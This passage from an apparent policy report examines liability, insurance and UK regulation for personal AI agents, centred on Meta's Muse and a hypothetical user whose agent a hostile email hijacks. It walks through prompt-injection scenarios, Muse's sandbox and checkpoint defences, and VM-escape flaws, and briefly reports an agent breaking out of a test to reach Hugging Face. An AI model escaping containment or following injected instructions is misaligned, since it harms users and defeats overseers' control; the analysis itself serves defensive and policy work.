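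Liability is easier to establish when no outsider was involved. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses the UKJT statement alongside an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which an agent broke out of a test and got into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction. Several developers reported similar break-ins that summer, so the next developer will find it hard to call such behaviour unforeseeable.

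### Proving the cause

The client also has to prove causation, which in English courts normally means showing that the harm would not have happened if the missing safeguard had been in place. The UKJT suggests that experts could help establish this by rerunning the system with different inputs or guardrails, much as Anthropic replayed its models' break-ins.

Suppose the agent leaks the contract in every rerun without an approval step. With the step, it still leaks the contract in 45 of 100 reruns, because Ruth's stand-in sometimes clicks "yes" without reading. The step would probably have prevented the leak, so the client wins on this point. If the contract leaked in 55 reruns, the client would lose, although the step would still have prevented nearly half the leaks. The results also depend on having the original emails and settings, which the provider may have deleted.

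The UKJT thinks courts can draw inferences in the claimant's favour if the defendant's failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. The final statement also discusses "material contribution". When several careless parties each contributed to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for it, it can be enough to show that a party's carelessness contributed materially. This could help the claimant if the provider's filter was weak and the employer had also given the agent far too much access.

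A court can reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault. Pinsent Masons cites the UKJT's examples of a user who doesn't follow instructions or doesn't step in when errors first appear. If Ruth's employer had switched off approvals, it might recover less from the provider. This wouldn't reduce the client's compensation, because the client had no control over the settings.

### Product liability

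Product liability can help people who can't prove carelessness, since they have to show instead that the product was defective. In Britain it offers little help with an email agent, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission announced in July 2025 that it would review how the act treats software.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes software, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If Ruth's provider launches on 8 December, the old rules apply until it substantially modifies the agent. The new rules have several features that suit agents:

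- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- A court can presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- The company can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply a security update.
- A stranger's part in the damage does not reduce the company's liability to the injured person.

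The directive nevertheless does not let the client claim for the leak of their bank details. It covers death, injury, property damage and the destruction or corruption of private data, but not a privacy breach or a purely financial loss by itself. If an attacked agent deleted Ruth's family photographs, she could claim the cost of restoring them. The EU had also proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but later abandoned it.

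The GDPR is a better route for the client, since it allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such distress need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, and that fear of misuse after a data breach can count as damage. It also ruled that the controller must prove its security was appropriate. But the claimant still has to prove actual damage.

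### What courts have decided

In the best-known decision, which concerns a chatbot rather than an agent, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to pay Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The UKJT takes a similar view of a business that presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority.

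In March 2026, in a case involving an actual agent, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet browser from using its shopping agent in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had given permission, but Amazon had not, and the judge thought Amazon would likely win on that basis. An appeals court paused the order later that month. The dispute matters to Ruth because her consent alone may not make her agent's access lawful. Neither case settles who pays when a stranger's email causes an agent to leak a contract.

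### When insurance helps

Insurance covers harm that firms could not pay for themselves, and it replaces a rare, ruinous loss with regular premiums. It works best when the insurer has enough past claims to estimate the risk and when failures at different customers are largely independent.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a €1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing about €10 million, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If all the companies use the same model and one bad update causes every loss, the average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. A small insurer could not survive that year, so it would limit or refuse cover.

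Agents do not currently meet these conditions well, because reliable claims data are scarce and many products run on the same few models. Some insurers have launched policies for AI failures, while others are excluding such failures from coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, so a company should check its policy before it connects an agent to clients' mail. Insurance that covers only the company's legal liability won't help a client who can't prove a claim.

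### Penalties and other enforcement

Regulators can act even when no victim sues. Under the GDPR, failing to secure data or report a breach can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is twice as high for violating the law's basic principles.

The largest recent British action on AI produced commitments from developers but no fines. In October 2026 the ICO named ten developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that had changed how they handle personal data or committed to do so. The changes should tell people more clearly what happens to their data, make it easier for them to use their rights and toughen the assessment of safeguards (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). They mainly concern the data companies use to train models, so they would do little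 for Ruth's client.

Ten AI developers promised the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that they would change their data practices after two years of scrutiny, according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The regulator still thinks current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with the law, and it is monitoring whether they keep their commitments. An eleventh company, xAI, is instead under formal investigation over its Grok chatbot.

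The ICO can also get results before anyone proves harm. The ICO's *We’re influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) describes changes by Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and reports that the regulator's work stopped some data processing until organisations could meet their legal obligations. A pause protects people more directly than a later fine, but only if the regulator learns of the practice in time.

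The ICO's work on agents is at an earlier stage. It has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, and it invited evidence on agents until 20 November. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, repeated the ICO's view that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* summarises a practical reason for this view from the ICO's earlier analysis, which is that organisations can still control what an agent may do and what information it can access.

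Regulators can fine companies for data breaches, but the fines can take years. In October 2025 the UK's ICO fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 breach that affected 6.6 million people. A security alert went off within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the infected device. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for failing to report a breach, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Neither case involved a hijacked agent.

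### How much this route can do

A clear advantage of acting after harm is that it deals with what an agent actually did. A court can hold a provider liable for letting an agent send contracts to strangers without placing any burden on a calendar assistant built on the same model. Courts can also raise the standard of care as better safeguards become common, without waiting for a new law.

The threat of a penalty does less to make a provider careful when the provider is unlikely to be caught. For example, a provider with €1 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to €20 million for poor security. If regulators discover one in 20 serious leaks and always impose the maximum fine, the provider can expect to pay an average of €1 million per leak. Avoiding fines alone would not justify spending €3 million on a safeguard that prevents one such leak. Lawsuits and lost customers add to the pressure,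 but they also depend on someone discovering the leak. Shavell makes this point about harm that never leads to a lawsuit, and it applies to regulators as well as courts.

Higher fines could make up for a low chance of detection, but only up to what a provider can pay, and they would punish the few companies that get caught while others hide similar leaks. Better logs and reporting seem more promising because the client gets a warning, the provider can find the flaw, and a court has evidence, but they must be in place before the incident. The most effective way to strengthen the response to harm is therefore a modest pre-release requirement that providers keep protected records of what their agents do and give affected people a way to obtain the relevant parts.

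Such records would make compensation for the fake invoice much more likely. But keeping the client's address private would have required an earlier safeguard, such as an approval step before the agent sends a file to an unknown recipient.

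## Meta's Muse before and after its launches in the United States and Britain

Meta's Muse is a real product much like Ruth's agent. It connects to its user's email, calendar and other accounts, and it can work in the background without supervision. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026. By 9 November it had more than 11 million users in the US and Canada, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). Meta launched it in Britain on 24 November, eleven weeks after the American launch. By then the company had spent several weeks in talks with British regulators.

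### How Meta designed Muse

Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that Meta designed Muse assuming that someone may be attacking the agent through the data it reads. Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on Meta's hardware and is supposed to be isolated from everyone else's. Ruth would share hers with her Muse. Inside it, a sealed container holds the agent's software, her working files and the tools the agent runs. Her passwords and the main safety programs stay outside the container. An attacker who gained full control inside the container would have only limited rights in the rest of the virtual machine.

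Suppose the hostile newsletter arrives in Ruth's inbox and tells Muse to forward her contract. Then roughly this happens:

1. Muse fetches her new mail without seeing her real password. Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, describes substitute tokens that the agent uses instead.
2. The newsletter enters the context window. A separate set of models checks what goes into the main model and what comes out, partly to look for prompt injection.
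3. If those checks miss the attack, the model tries to send the contract to the attacker. The request has to pass through Sentinel, a checkpoint for all contact with the outside world that the agent can't override.
4. Sentinel can stop the request. For sensitive actions, Muse can also ask for Ruth's approval.

These layers help less when the attack only marks the contract message as read. Muse needs permission to mark messages as read to sort Ruth's mail, and no file leaves the virtual machine. Sentinel would have to recognize that Ruth didn't want this message marked, which is the same judgment the model got wrong.

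Muse also has all three properties in Meta's own Agents Rule of Two, so its security depends heavily on how well Sentinel and the approval requests work. Sheasha expects Muse to keep making mistakes even with these safeguards, but fewer and less damaging ones.

Muse can write its own connectors to new services and edit itself, which limits what any test before release could cover. Before launch, Meta could test the barriers that contain the agent, but not every tool that millions of copies would later write.

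The virtual machine also protects Ruth more from other users than from Meta. Sheasha says the machine sends out "limited data" to give the model the text it needs to process and to measure how the product performs. Whittaker's objection to giving one company access across applications therefore still applies.

### What Meta found before the US launch

Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026. Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended, with access to their inboxes, calendars and a command line, "didn't always work out as planned". Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injection sometimes got past the safeguards in tests before launch. This is unsurprising, since attackers in the 2026 competition succeeded against all 13 models they tried.

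The most serious known flaw was a "VM escape", which lets someone inside one virtual machine reach the computer that runs it, or other users' virtual machines. It had little to do with language models. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes several weaknesses that Meta's engineers found in the weeks before 8 September, including some in KVM, the Linux software that keeps virtual machines apart. At least one could have given an ordinary Muse user access to sensitive internal Meta databases.

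Because users share a virtual machine with their agent, anyone could have signed up for Muse and attacked from their own account, without needing to trick the agent. Neither Sentinel nor Ruth's approvals would have stopped the attack, because it would have bypassed her agent.

Koebler relies on an anonymous source at Meta and on internal documents, including a post that three executives wrote to staff on 18 September. The post confirms "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" and an effort to harden the service that began on 27 August, twelve days before launch. The problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and security teams worked nights and weekends on it. The source called the results "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable.

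The evidence for the flaws is strong, because Meta's own executives described them. The support for the prediction of a breach is weaker, since it is one person's account of what colleagues believe. Koebler also points out that a late security push isn't unusual before a major launch. In its reply, Meta said it was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

Meta fixed these flaws even though no law required a security test. It had good reason to, because an escape threatened its own databases as well as its customers, so in Shavell's terms it would have borne much of the harm itself. Meta has less to lose when Muse tells an airline about Ruth's illness, so its speed in August is weak evidence that it would fix small privacy leaks as quickly.

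### What was not ready on launch day

Some of the hardening was probably unfinished when the first customers arrived. According to the executives' post, the work lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", and Muse launched less than two weeks after it began. The work included reducing what the agents could reach on Meta's systems and restricting which network addresses the machines running them could contact. Koebler doesn't date each change, but by 18 September, ten days after launch, the executives described the effort as largely in the past, so these protections were probably in place by then.

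Public testing also started late. Before launch, Meta paid invited researchers to report flaws through a private programme. It opened the programme to everyone on 8 September, when the product already had customers. Researchers can earn up to $300,000 for a VM escape and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Rewards this large give them a reason to tell Meta first.

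Meta later agreed in Britain to revised terms and a monitoring scheme with the data protection regulator. American users had also started without either of these. The British regulators' statements cover only British users, so they are not evidence that Americans have since received either.

### Problems reported after the US launch

Koebler notes that outside researchers have found several other security issues since the launch. Reuters reported one such flaw. Another report was about an export of Muse's file system, which Meta called intended behaviour. Reports of exposed conversations also appeared in October.

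Whether Meta's answer about the export is good depends on what the export contains. Ruth might well want a copy of the working files in the container's file system, for instance to move to a rival service. But an export that also included passwords from outside the container would break the separation the design relies on. Even an export without those passwords could help an attacker, because a hijacked agent might create one and send the attacker all of her files at once.

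Undoing the exposure of conversations is harder than fixing a software flaw. The exposure can also affect people other than the user, since a summary of the user's inbox may include another person's news about their marriage.

| Problem | Who found it, and when | Fixed before users were exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by an unattended agent | Meta's staff, from early 2026 | Only partly, since Meta expects more mistakes |
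| Prompt injection that got past safeguards | Tests before the US launch | Only partly, since Meta still pays for reports of successful attacks |
| VM escapes | Meta's engineers, shortly before the US launch | Meta rushed out fixes before launch, but hardening probably continued afterwards |
| Flaw reported by Reuters | An outside researcher, after the US launch | No |
| File-system export | Reported after the US launch | No, and Meta calls it intended |
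| Exposed conversations | Reported in October | No |

The table shows that careful internal testing missed problems that came to light within weeks of release, as happened with Anthropic's hacking tests. It supports only limited conclusions. Most outsiders could not examine Muse before 8 September, so their findings came later. The table also leaves out flaws that Meta fixed quietly and flaws that nobody has found.

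### Britain's regulators prepare for personal agents

British regulators had time to prepare because Muse launched elsewhere first. On 30 October the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It sets out how existing law applies to personal agents, what each regulator is already doing and how the four will work together, but it creates no new duties.

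On 16 November, eight days before Muse launched, the same regulators wrote to ministers, including the Chancellor and the minister for AI. According to the DRCF's (2026) summary, the letter describes this joint work and what the regulators expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes a complaint from the letter that, although some firms had come to the regulators early, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The quoted sentence doesn't name the firms.

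Loosemore, who helped set up the British government's digital service, thinks the regulators were ahead of the government itself. The regulators are mainly concerned with consumers, and he knows of no senior minister or official who has said how agents should use public services for citizens. An agent's mistake in a benefit claim could do more harm than an order for the wrong shoes, because it could leave someone without money for rent, and that person can't switch to another government.

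### The launch of 24 November

Three of the four regulators published something about agents on the day of the British launch. The CMA, which enforces consumer law, gave the fullest account (CMA, 2026). It had talked to Meta for several weeks, starting when the company told it about the planned launch, about how Meta presents Muse to consumers and whether its terms reflect consumers' legal rights. Meta then changed the terms to make them "fairer for consumers".

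The CMA did not publish the clauses that changed, as Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) points out. The changes may have followed the CMA's general advice that terms should match the advertising and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. If Meta's first draft had made Ruth responsible for everything her agent did, a fairer version might let her recover money that Muse spent by mistake. This is a guess that could only be confirmed by comparing the two versions of the terms.

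Radar Digital's headline describes the changes as required, while the CMA says only that Meta made them after the talks. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a company is not entirely free to refuse a request from a regulator that can fine it. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first.

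The CMA also wants users to get the right information when they need it, including the possible consequences of giving an agent more access or freedom to act. It is still in talks with Meta and is reviewing how Muse works in practice. The CMA and the Information Commission (formerly the ICO) advise people to start with the most limited mode and to check whether a permission covers one task or lasts indefinitely. This advice is sensible but demanding for users, and the CMA itself accepts that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent can fail.

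The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) the same day, with expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026), the FCA's main warning is that a company must work out whether its agent provides regulated services, such as financial advice or payments, and that calling itself a technology provider does not exempt it. If Muse only types Ruth's card number into a hotel's website, it may fall outside these rules. If it recommends a particular investment, it is much closer to regulated advice. A firm generally needs permission before it offers regulated services in Britain, so financial law already imposes a strict pre-release rule on part of what agents could do.

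Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* that concerns continued after the launch about what kinds of user data Muse may be accessing.

### What the voluntary monitoring scheme covers

The ICO told Meta before launch that people must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, applies this to "users and the wider public", which would include Tom. His central demand is that developers build in privacy from the outset. In November, the ICO also published its initial expectations for consumer agents in a notice that reminded developers of their data protection duties.

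Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as they develop. The ICO's statement does not specify reporting dates, any figures that Meta must supply or a penalty for leaving the scheme.

Because the scheme is voluntary, the ICO can't use it to force Meta to hand over a particular log, delay an update or switch off a feature. It would need to use its ordinary legal powers, which it has with or without the scheme. It can formally demand information, order a company to stop some processing, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The scheme can help the ICO learn of a problem sooner, since it may hear about the problem without first knowing enough to ask the right question.

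User feedback will miss concealed attacks and most harm to outsiders like Tom. The CMA's online form for people's experiences with agents has the same weakness. The scheme would be more useful if Meta also reported how many injection attempts its filters caught, how often Sentinel blocked an action, and how many private facts Muse disclosed in regular tests with invented mailboxes.

### Whether the talks made Muse safer

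If the British launch turns out to have a better record than the American one, that alone would be weak evidence for early engagement, because British users received a product that Meta had been repairing for eleven weeks. They also benefit from the fixes for the VM escapes, which Meta's engineers found before the US launch. Nothing suggests that British regulators had any part in finding them.

The talks were also early only relative to the British launch. Meta's staff had been using Muse since early 2026, and the CMA says its talks took place in the "past several weeks". By then, millions of people were using the basic design. Regulators could still influence terms, warnings and default settings, but it was late to ask for something like CaMeL's separate planning and reading models.

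The record is also short, since Muse had been available in Britain for only eleven days by 5 December. If no failures occur among *n* users, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if none of the first 100,000 British users suffered a leak, the rate could be as high as about 3 in 100,000, or 330 leaks among 11 million users.

A fairer comparison would use people who joined in both countries at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group below contains 100,000 new users:

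| Group | Serious complaints in the first month |
|---|---|
| Americans who joined in September | 40 |
| Americans who joined in late November | 14 |
| Britons who joined in late November | 12 |

The British launch drew 28 fewer complaints than the American one, but only two of those could be due to the talks, because complaints in America had fallen by 26 between the launches. A gap of two could easily arise by chance. Each group would need about 2.6 million people for the same difference in rates to stand out clearly.

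Even this comparison could mislead in either direction. British regulators have asked people to report problems, so Britain could record more complaints for the same number of failures. If Meta makes a change the ICO wanted and applies it worldwide, the American figures would improve too, and the difference between the countries would disappear because the talks had worked.

Records of what a company planned before the talks would be better evidence. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026), which leads EU data protection supervision of many large technology companies, published a good example on 4 December. It reports that several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through agents or similar tools, and that they committed not to after the regulator objected. The DPC doesn't name the companies, so this can't be counted as a change to Muse. It is also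 a regulator's account of its own success, and the outcome depends on the companies keeping their word. But the original plans show what would probably have happened without the talks, which a comparison of launch dates can't show.

The practice the companies gave up would also have affected people like Tom. The DPC specifically raises the situation of people who write to someone without knowing that person uses an agent.

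Independent testers could also use invented accounts to run the same attacks and everyday tasks on the British and American versions of Muse on the same day. That would separate the effect of different settings from the effect of later software. It would not show whether the talks caused the different settings, since Meta might have chosen them for Britain anyway. Dated records of the talks could help settle that.

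More launches will also help, and the CMA expects similar agents to reach Britain in the coming months. If some companies approach regulators during design and others only just before release, researchers could compare their products. Companies that come early may be more careful to begin with, so the comparison should account for how well each company's earlier products protected users. It should also focus on failures that talks with regulators could have prevented, such as misleading permissions or unexpected uses of private messages. For Muse, Meta and the CMA could start by publishing the old and new terms side by side.
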